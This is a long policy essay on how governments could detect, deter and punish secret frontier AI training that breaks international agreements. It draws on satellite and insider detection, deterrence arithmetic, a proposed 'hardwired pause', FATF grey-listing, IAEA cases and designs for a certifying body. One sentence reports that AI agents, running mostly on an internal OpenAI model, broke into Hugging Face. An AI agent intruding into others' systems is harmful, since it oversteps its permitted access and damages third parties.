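Agencies also make mistakes. Before the 2003 war in Iraq, American intelligence relied on a defector codenamed Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. An international body would have no spies of its own and would depend on governments with their own interests. Those governments might withhold a true report to protect a source, or pass on a doubtful one because it suits them. The body therefore needs a way to check tips, and Baker and colleagues suggest using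 satellite images and public information together with inspections of suspect sites.

Employees may know both where the chips are and what they are for. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's secret nuclear weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. A secure reporting channel and a promise of asylum might encourage others to come forward, but few people would take such a risk, and a small project has fewer employees who could report it.

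A small project can still be important. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could do forbidden research on a secret group of chips, then use the results in a larger run at a monitored site. Inspectors who looked only for hidden data centres big enough to train a frontier model would miss the secret research, though an employee might report it.

### Combining weak evidence

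Scher and colleagues would combine nearly all of these methods to locate existing chips. Suppose satellite pictures have a 40 percent chance of revealing a hidden site, electricity records 30 percent and insiders 50 percent (all invented figures). If the methods are independent, the chance that all three miss the site is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so the chance that at least one finds it is 79 percent.

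In practice the three methods would often miss the same sites, because a small data centre is harder to photograph, uses less electricity and employs fewer people. Suppose half the hidden sites are conspicuous, and the methods find 70, 55 and 85 percent of those, but only 10, 5 and 15 percent of the others. The averages are still 40, 30 and 50 percent, but the combined chance of detection falls to 63 percent overall and is only 27 percent for the inconspicuous half. A new method is therefore most valuable if it finds sites the others miss, even if its average success rate is low.

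False alarms limit how much use the body can make of a detection method. Suppose analysts have a list of 1,000 suspected sites, of which 2 percent, or 20, really hide forbidden chips. A test that catches 80 percent of the illicit sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the innocent ones gives

- 0.80 × 20 = 16 real alarms
- 0.05 × 980 = 49 false alarms.

Only 16 of the 65 alarms, about a quarter, are real. Applying a second, independent test with the same error rates to those 65 sites would leave about 13 real alarms and two or three false ones. But it would also clear about three guilty sites, so overall detection would drop from 80 to 64 percent.

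Testing every data centre would be impractical because there would be too many false alarms. If one of 10,000 data centres were illicit, the first test would raise about 500 false alarms and at most one correct one. Analysts would need to narrow the list with sales records or tips before sending anyone to inspect a site.

The usual last step is a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place that the host country hasn't declared. After each false alarm, foreigners search an innocent site, which may hold commercial or military secrets. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to demand such inspections since 1997 and have apparently never used it. A body that was wrong three times out of four would probably lose its members' cooperation quickly.

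### How quickly the discovery has to come

Discovering a hidden training run does little good if the others no longer have time to respond. Restraint in the repeated game requires wᵏ ≥ 1/3 when cheating can stay hidden for k rounds. Including the chance p that a round of racing alone settles the contest for good gives

[w(1 − p)]ᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If a round is one month and a government values each month at 97 percent of the one before (w = 0.97), the longest delay at which it is still deterred from cheating depends heavily on p.

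| Chance per month that racing alone settles the contest | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 36 months |
| 5% | 13 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 4 months |

Nobody knows p, but the speed of AI progress suggests how much a cheat could gain during a delay. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

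| Time before discovery | Growth at the older pace | Growth at the November 2026 pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A secret project would probably progress more slowly than this, since it would have fewer chips and staff than the whole industry. But the delays that were tolerable in nuclear inspection look far too long for AI. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Six months of undetected progress could therefore be about as large as the present American lead. A new data centre at least gives some warning, because construction takes many months and may be visible before any chips are switched on.

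*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leader starts six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to discover this and restart before the follower catches up. The time available to do so falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two, because both countries keep adding chips that a cheat could use. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a violation is therefore fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

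A shorter window requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the agreement is worth to it. In Gan's main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost makes an agreement impossible from the start.

At the beginning, a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, because both sides already do fairly well under the agreement. But if a government cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged its interests, it succeeds 68 percent of the time. A country that wants to be safe even then would have to monitor more than it takes to deter a rational rival.

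Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The model also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is decisive in itself. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out a three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first after restarting.

The longer governments wait before agreeing to pause, the faster they will need to detect cheating. Existing AI models help researchers build better ones, so the more capable they are when a pause starts, the less time a cheat needs to reach a dangerous level. *AI breakout time* borrows its term for this period from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

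### The hardwired pause

One proposal would stop the growth in chips that shortens Gan's window. In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which would run existing models efficiently but be impractical for training new ones. Governments would register and monitor the old chips until they could retire them.

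Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both co-authors, made the case in Nautilus. They also wrote an opinion piece with the economist Barry Eichengreen, published in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. Some inference-only chips could have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Companies already make such chips, but these sell poorly because better models keep superseding the built-in ones. A pause would remove that problem. Scientists could still use training chips for declared work in internationally governed "preserves".

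The plan rests on several assumptions:

- The United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other has stopped.
- A few countries continue to control essential parts of the chip supply chain.
- Governments can find most of the training chips that already exist.
- Training a model well beyond today's best continues to need a very large site.

Today's figures support the last assumption. Fithian estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips. According to the opinion piece, going significantly further would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. The supply chain is also still narrow. ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. Fithian thinks China, which has come closest to making everything itself, is still some way off.

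Holliday gives ten years as a possible duration, and the opinion piece says "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Suppose a forbidden model would need a million of today's chips for five months. Training would have to become a hundred times more efficient before 10,000 chips could do the same work in that time, and satellites may miss a site with fewer chips than that. This hundredfold gain would take a little over four years if efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, and between six and seven if it doubles. For the margin to last ten years, efficiency can't improve by more than about 1.6 times a year.

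The pause would slow these gains by preventing large experiments. It would also make training chips scarcer each year, so a cheat might not find 10,000 that worked. The claimed decade is plausible if both effects are strong, but nobody has tested either.

Timing is a more immediate difficulty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a warning that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace what is already in use. Until that happens, a hardwired pause would depend on monitoring millions of ordinary training chips with methods that are mostly unfinished. Old chips could be useful for training even if they were scattered. Start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across several continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are far smaller than frontier ones, but the methods are improving quickly.

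Reinforcement learning weakens the distinction between training chips and inference-only chips, because an inference-only chip that runs any model could still generate the practice attempts used in training. A chip with one model built in would be much safer, but nobody could update the model to fix a flaw.

The opinion piece acknowledges that policymakers may lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that countries might abandon the pause if existing chips are not counted thoroughly enough. Companies whose models were approved could also become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. China would have another reason to hesitate, because it would enter the pause with far fewer training chips than the United States.

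*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI* (Lui, 2026) warns against devoting most technical and political effort to proving that chips do only inference. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed limits. Lui considers this arguably harder technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

Unlike better detectors, the hardwired pause would give governments months or years to notice that a rival had started racing again, as long as the old training chips were gone. The rival would have to restart chip production and install the new chips before it could begin a large run, and chip factories are among the hardest industrial sites to hide. Holliday thinks the hardest part may be persuading governments to adopt the pause.

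## Responding to a breach of the rules

Early warning of a breach is useful only if governments act on it. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and inspectors at a declared data centre can't account for 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The body's technical staff would first ask the host government for an explanation by a set date, and the government would get the records from the company. If the explanation was inadequate, the staff would investigate further and issue a finding. Member governments would then decide whether the rules had been broken and how to respond. Customs offices, export agencies and regulators in each country would carry out any penalty, because an international body has no such agencies of its own. Member governments would eventually have to decide that the country had put things right, since a country that can't get a penalty lifted has little reason to change.

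The table compares who decides at each step in two existing organisations and in a body that certifies countries, the design described below.

| Step | IAEA | FATF | Certifying body for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for explanation | Inspectors and the director general | Assessors from other countries | Technical staff |
| Technical finding | The director general | The assessors, in a draft report | Technical staff |
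| Political decision | A board of 35 countries, then the UN Security Council | All members, by consensus | A board of governments |
| Penalty | The Security Council, or governments acting alone | National regulators and banks | National trade authorities |
| Return to good standing | The board and the Council | All members, after a site visit | The board, after a new review |

A site with 100,000 chips can finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, long before the body's first letter would arrive. An interim order would therefore have to cover the finished model and require the owner to seal the weights and not use them until the staff reached a finding. It would also help if the staff could publish that finding on a fixed date even when the board was deadlocked, because governments that believed the finding could then act alone.

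### How large the penalty has to be

Let p be the chance that others catch a cheat, L the cheat's loss if they do, and G its gain if they don't. Cheating does not pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

If a breach has an 80% chance of being detected, deterring it requires a loss from being caught that exceeds a quarter of the gain from going undetected, but at 30% the loss must exceed about 2.3 times the gain. The chance of detection depends on how well inspectors can combine satellite pictures, records and tips.

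The formula assumes that a country caught breaking the rules gains nothing from the breach. But a country caught after a training run still has the model, and its engineers have learned from making it. If the country keeps a share s of the gain, the loss must exceed G × [(1 − p)/p + s] to deter it.

| Chance of detection | Loss needed if the cheat keeps nothing | If it keeps half the gain | If it keeps everything |
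| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.25 × G | 0.75 × G | 1.25 × G |
| 0.5 | 1 × G | 1.5 × G | 2 × G |
| 0.3 | 2.3 × G | 2.8 × G | 3.3 × G |
| 0.1 | 9 × G | 9.5 × G | 10 × G |

When detection rates are high, forcing a violator to delete the model deters violations more than anything else in the table, but it does not erase what the engineers learned.

Governments may also catch a cheat and do nothing. Suppose inspectors spot 80 percent of breaches, reach a firm finding in 70 percent of those cases, and governments act on 60 percent of the findings (all invented figures). Only 34 percent of breaches then lead to a penalty. To deter cheating, the penalty has to be about twice the gain, even if punished cheats also forfeit that gain. That is nearly eight times the penalty needed if every detected breach were punished. A board that acts reliably can therefore deter cheating as much as better sensors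 can.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would check governments instead of checking companies directly. It would certify a country that had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to impose any penalties itself.

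Trager and colleagues suggest, as one possible standard, that countries license training runs above about 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train on a large scale, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

Certified countries would refuse to import products that rely on an uncertified country's AI, and would stop selling that country chips and other inputs. In a stronger version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law to get certified. Governments usually hesitate to punish a partner, because each would prefer that another bore the cost. Restrictions already in law would apply unless a government changed them, which would put its own certificate at risk. Trager and colleagues concede that this version is harder to launch and that the departure of one major market could lead others to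 leave.

A 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues found that most international treaties failed to produce their intended effects and that treaties tied to trade or finance did better. This is encouraging but weak evidence about how an AI treaty would perform, since governments may simply find trade rules easier to agree on and keep.

In a Foreign Affairs article of 3 December, Trager (2026) argues that governments could set up an international body for frontier AI within months through a summit declaration, without a treaty. Its standards might forbid models that pose severe biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow AI to develop its own successors only if people strictly supervise the work and can stop it. Laws are public, so the body could check whether the United States requires incident reports without an on-site inspection.

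Trager would also have companies that rent out computing power look for suspicious activity on their machines and report it, according to a Bulgarian summary by Actualno. Financial regulators use banks in much the same way. If every member imposed the same duty, a provider would have less reason to fear losing customers to a laxer country. But some of the largest cloud companies develop frontier AI themselves or own part of a company that does, so Google, for example, would have to report on itself. A developer with its own data centres would have no outside provider to report on it.

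The 2023 proposal excludes AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager also accepts that certification could not stop a secret state programme unless governments added chip tracking and on-site inspections. The system would work better against careless companies and weak regulators than against a government that was breaking the rules itself.

### How the FATF gets banks to act

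Trager's main model, the FATF, began in 1989 as a short paragraph in a G7 declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

In a review, experts from other countries read a country's laws, visit it, and grade its laws and 11 practical outcomes, such as whether prosecutors convict money launderers. The members then discuss and adopt the experts' report. A country with poor grades normally has a year to improve before it risks joining the grey list. Countries on that list have promised to fix their failings by agreed dates (FATF, *grey list*, 2026). The black list is for the worst cases. FATF asks all countries to look more closely at dealings with countries on it, and sometimes to take countermeasures (FATF, 2025). After the October 2026 meeting, 18 jurisdictions were on the grey list, and Iran, Myanmar and North Korea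 were on the black list (Sky News Arabia, *إمارة موناكو و3 دول تخرج من "القائمة الرمادية" لغسل الأموال*).

The FATF has no authority over banks, but national regulators can fine a bank billions for mishandling a risky customer. The bank may also lose the partner banks it needs to make payments in dollars. Many banks find it cheaper to stop doing business with a listed country altogether.

*Do Warnings Change Behavior* estimates that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is $325 million to $650 million a quarter. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, found a larger fall, averaging 7.6 percent of GDP. Both estimates are large enough for a finance minister to notice, but the effect of the list is hard to isolate because listed countries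 often have other troubles that deter investors.

Listing also seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker than others to criminalize terrorist financing. In Monaco, money-laundering convictions rose from three in 2021 to 28 in 2025. In October 2026 the FATF took four countries off its grey list: Monaco and Côte d'Ivoire after two years, Bulgaria after three and the Democratic Republic of the Congo after four. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* reports that all four had completed their action plans and passed site visits. An AI body would have to move much faster. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they will grow about a hundredfold in two years.

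There is less evidence that the FATF reduces crime. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 percent of laundered money. A country can pass every recommended law and still convict hardly anyone, so the FATF began grading outcomes as well as laws.

Listing also harms people who have done nothing wrong, including migrants sending money home and charities that lose their bank accounts. Poor countries struggle most to meet the standards. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, assessors gave the lowest grade to 84 percent of the outcomes they reviewed in the world's least developed countries.

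Politics influences the lists too. In 2021 India's foreign minister credited the Indian government with keeping Pakistan on the grey list. The FATF has listed some of its own members, including Türkiye and South Africa, but never the United States, although its 2016 review gave the lowest grade to American rules on hidden company ownership. The members adopted a new review of the United States in October 2026, for publication in December.

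### Which AI goods governments could withhold

In Fortune (2026), Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control. Nuclear weapons came from state programmes with identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. The comparison with finance depends on whether some AI resource is as indispensable as access to dollars.

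| Good | Who could withhold it | How soon it would hurt | How the target could cope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading models | Mainly the United States | At once | Switch to open-weight models |
| Cloud computing | The United States and countries that host data centres | Within days | Use its own chips |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Over months or years | Keep using old chips, or smuggle new ones |
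| Chipmaking machines, optics and materials | The Netherlands, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Over years | Build its own industry |
| Customers for AI products | Any large market | Within months | Sell elsewhere |

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that many of the steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers each, while each sensitive good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off a country's supply, but any one of them could also undermine the embargo by refusing to take part.

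Withholding a model is the penalty that takes effect fastest. According to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), the American order in June against Anthropic's advanced models took two of them offline worldwide for 18 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) warns that American developers learned the government could suspend their main products with little notice. The shutdown also affected customers who had broken no rules. An international body would need smaller penalties too, such as withholding only the newest model or refusing new chip orders while existing data centres kept running.

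A threat also works only if the target still has something to lose. The United States and its partners already deny China their most advanced chips and chipmaking machines, so threatening to withhold these would add almost nothing to L. To make the threat effective, they would first have to restore some of the trade, and governments that want to preserve the American lead would resist that.

### What national law already supplies

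A certifying body would start by reading existing laws. In 2026 it would find several useful pieces and no complete system.

| Rule | Starts | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Duties for developers, backed by fines and market restrictions |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
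| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety plans, reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight |

The European rules carry the heaviest penalties. The Next Web reports that the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of detection is one half and the company keeps everything it gained, that fine deters only breaches worth less than $750 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, which could cost a developer far more. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (Haggard and McKinney,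 2026) notes that the EU left these rules intact in July but postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, because the standards and tools for checking compliance weren't ready.

A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in under 11 minutes. The American state laws are therefore more useful for gathering evidence than for deterrence. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

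Six companies signed the White House accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They promised controls to stop their models from hacking other systems, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the text says only that it may make sense to turn these promises into law "over time". Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

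The companies have since agreed to appoint their internal teams and auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The accord names no common auditor or testing method (*US AI accord*, Business Standard), so two companies could pass very different audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. California has partly addressed it with new laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors.

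If certification required compulsory outside audits nationwide, the United States would currently fail. The FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, would introduce independent evaluation and stronger internal risk management. Until this or a similar law passes, a company that breaks the accord faces bad publicity and perhaps a consumer-protection case, but no penalty under the accord.

### Help or punishment

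A country that fails a review may be unable or unwilling to comply. The American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in "On Compliance" (1993) that governments seldom break treaties deliberately. They blamed most breaches on unclear rules, governments' limited ability to carry out their promises, and the time it takes to make changes. Penalties do little to solve these problems, and they are costly and hard to organise. Chayes and Chayes preferred regular reporting, technical help, ways to settle disputes and steady pressure on governments to explain themselves.

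George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that governments may keep most treaties because most treaties require little change. They called a treaty deep if it makes governments behave very differently from how they would without it. A deeper treaty usually makes cheating more profitable, so G rises in the deterrence formula and L has to rise too. A good record with shallow treaties is therefore weak evidence that governments would keep a deep one.

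The political scientist Ronald Mitchell studied a case that supports both sides. Early rules on oil pollution limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Many operators ignored the limits because hardly anyone could see a violation in mid-ocean. Later rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Complying with these rules cost owners more, but nearly all of them did so, because builders and insurers wanted the right certificates and ports could detain ships that lacked them. Clearer rules helped, as Chayes and Chayes would expect, but so did the threat of losing access to ports.

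Most rules that governments have discussed for AI are shallow. A developer that files an incident report late may have misunderstood what happened, as OpenAI's responders did in early July, or the definition of an incident may be vague. A new regulator may have too few engineers to read the report. Training, a clearer form and a deadline for improvement are sensible responses to such problems, while a trade ban would be disproportionate. The FATF decided in October to introduce tailored assessments for countries with little capacity.

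A limit on frontier training is deep, meaning that it requires developers to give up training they would otherwise do. A developer that secretly exceeded it could gain a commercial or military lead, and a staff shortage would not cause a developer to train a model on 100,000 chips. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that deep agreements need stronger enforcement is therefore the better one here, though some breaches will still be mistakes, for instance about whether reinforcement learning counts towards the limit.

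Whether a country hid the breach is a reasonable way to separate the two kinds. A country that reports its own overrun and seals the model could get help and a short suspension of new chip orders. A country that falsified its records or ran a hidden cable out of the building should face a much larger penalty, because it meant to cheat and because hiding the breach made it less likely to be detected. This difference in penalties also rewards governments for reporting breaches early.

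### A breach by the United States or China

The IAEA has dealt with three governments that mostly meant to cheat or hide their work. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites for years while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme nearby, which came to light after it lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency's board found Iraq in breach that July, and inspectors then dismantled the programme using powers that Iraq had accepted only after its defeat. In March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

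In 1992, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea refused a special inspection, and in April 1993 the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States then froze plutonium production from 1994 until 2002. After the freeze ended, North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, in October 2006, tested a bomb. The Council imposed its first sanctions over the nuclear programme five days after the test, more than 13 years after the board's report.

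An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in 2002. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in 2005, and UN sanctions began in December 2006. The 2015 nuclear agreement lifted most of them but let any of the main parties bring them back unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no country could protect Iran with a veto. This mechanism resembles Trager's automatic trade restrictions, and it worked in the narrow sense that Britain, France and Germany restored the sanctions in September 2025 over Russian and Chinese objections. But by then the agreement had largely collapsed. The United States had left it in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. In June 2025 the board again found Iran in breach, and Israel attacked the next day.

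The board has been gentler with some countries. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in breach. South Korea had reported the work itself and cooperated with inspectors, which is a good reason for leniency, but it was also an American ally.

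None of these countries had a veto in the Security Council. The United States and China do, so referring either to the Council would achieve nothing. According to Actualno, Trager would give both countries permanent seats in the new body's core group but would not exempt them from the body's rules. The group would decide by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself unless the charter stopped members from voting on their own cases. If they were left out of the core group, they would probably not join the body at all.

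The United States and China might respond to each other's breaches more effectively than any board could. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence forbade it. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States stayed in the treaty but refused to complete a new one on nuclear weapons until the radar was gone. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and promised to dismantle the radar. The pressure took six years to work, and it worked because the Soviet Union wanted the new treaty.

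If one government breaks an AI agreement, the obvious response is for the other to resume training. That threat deters a government that values the other's restraint, but carrying it out would restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. A limited response would be safer. If China trained one model above the limit, the United States could train one of the same size and then stop. Both governments would need to trust the body's estimate of each model's size, or each would think the other had gone further.

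Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty and prefers to shield them, while China can't accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights and training processes. Certification avoids most of China's objection, because Chinese regulators would inspect Chinese companies, but Americans would then lack the independent evidence they would want before believing the result.

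### Market access as a penalty

Trager thinks a certifying body would be worthwhile even if the United States and China stayed out at first, because American and Chinese companies want to sell in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr similarly propose that middle powers open their combined markets only to companies that test models before release and submit to independent audits. LaForge and Orr want these countries to prepare a common position for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

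Countries can put more pressure on a developer by combining their markets. Suppose the required tests and delays would cost a developer $3 billion a year. It would rather leave a country that provides $1 billion of its annual revenue than comply, but a group of countries that provides $15 billion could make it comply. Each member would still be tempted to let a popular model in while the others kept it out, and the group would break up unless members that did so also lost something.

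Threats of this kind have changed American policy before. In March 2002 President Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important states, and Bush dropped his tariffs in December 2003. But that dispute concerned one industry, and an American government that considers AI a matter of national survival would give way less easily. It could also retaliate with tariffs or by withholding American models.

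*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that middle powers can't enforce a pause but can bring rivals together and draft standards that the rivals would not propose to each other. Britain may try something between enforcing a pause and convening rivals. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to agree an AI pact at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos, a Greek news site summarising Politico. An official familiar with the plan called it almost a coalition of the willing, although Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval for a pact covering the whole G20.

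Market access gives a developer a reason to make the products it sells abroad safer, but it has much less influence over models the developer keeps for its own research. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI kept for this purpose. To influence how a company handles its internal models, importing countries would have to refuse all its products if it trained or tested any model without the agreed precautions. They would then need evidence from inside the company, and without the cooperation of the American or Chinese government, they would depend largely on auditors the company had hired.

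## Whether one organisation should do all three jobs

An importing country that distrusts a developer's hired auditors would prefer inspectors who don't answer to the developer, and an international body could employ them. The same body could run the incident registry and host the talks about who holds back. Combining the jobs would save money and spare developers from answering the same questions several times. But some of these jobs interfere with each other, as people in aviation, climate science and nuclear inspection have found.

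### Where the jobs help and hinder each other

Inspectors can supply the facts that a bargain depends on. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the United States and the European Union promised to lift sanctions once Iran had put about two thirds of its centrifuges into storage, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled an unfinished reactor. On 16 January 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had done so, and the sanctions relief began the same day, without either side having to rely on the other's word. Under an AI deal, chip exports could similarly resume once inspectors confirm that a country has registered its old chips.

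Incident reporting and punishment are a bad combination. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk prosecution if they reported their own mistakes, and their employer received 15 reports in a year. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that kept such reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from most penalties. The employer received 980 reports the next year, surely because controllers had become more willing to report incidents.

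The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 10, and a hidden incident has a 20 percent chance of coming out. The penalty for hiding it then has to be four times the cost of reporting, or 40. Now suppose the registry passes its reports to inspectors, and each report has a 30 percent chance of leading to a fine of 100. The expected cost of reporting rises to 40, and the penalty for hiding has to rise to 160.

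The American aviation regulator started a reporting scheme for pilots in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the office that could suspend their licences, so NASA collects the reports instead. The protection for pilots who report doesn't cover crimes. An AI registry would need a similar exception, or a developer could confess to a forbidden training run and claim immunity.

Bargaining can distort scientific findings. In April 2014, government delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of an IPCC report on cutting emissions. Some objected to charts that grouped countries by income and showed whose emissions had grown, because the grouping might count against them in the climate talks due to end in Paris the next year. The delegates cut the charts from the summary, though the scientists kept them in the full report. The economist Robert Stavins, who had helped lead the chapter on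 international cooperation, complained that the delegates had also cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. An AI panel's estimate of how efficiently China trains its models would be just as sensitive if negotiators meant to use it to set China's limit.

Handing out benefits can also conflict with policing. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, after critics had complained for years that an agency promoting nuclear power couldn't regulate it strictly. The IAEA still does both. In an AI body, the officials running an access programme would want to keep as many members as possible, while the inspectors might need to have a member cut off.

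These cases favour keeping the registry and the scientific panel outside any organisation that negotiates limits or punishes breaches. Inspectors and negotiators have more to gain from working closely together, as long as the negotiators can't edit the inspectors' findings.

### The main designs compared

Two surveys from 2023 describe the options but leave open how many organisations there should be. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts eight functions into four possible institutions: a commission to assess the science, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a joint project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals and finds seven models, including one for emergency response. Both surveys list scientific assessment separately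 from enforcement.

The table compares four designs that divide the work differently.

| | Single agency | Several linked bodies | US-China core | Joint project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Probably American allies first | Different countries in each | Two countries, then others | States that pay or contribute chips |
| Who decides | A board of governments | Each body separately | Both governments | The partners, perhaps each with a veto |
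| How fast | Years to set up, longer to inspect | Quick for easy tasks | Weeks, if both are willing | Slow to set up |
| What it can see | Declared chips, sites and test results | A lot in some areas, nothing in others | What the two show each other, plus their own intelligence | Everything inside the project |
| What companies do | Report and admit inspectors | Join some bodies as members | Follow their own government's orders | Work as contractors or partners |

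How quickly an international body can make decisions depends largely on its membership and voting rules. Suppose each member has an independent 3 percent chance (an invented figure) of objecting to a decision. If everyone must consent, two members will agree 94 percent of the time, 20 members 54 percent, and all 193 UN members less than 1 percent. The International Civil Aviation Organization can update technical rules without unanimous consent or a new treaty. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of member states object.

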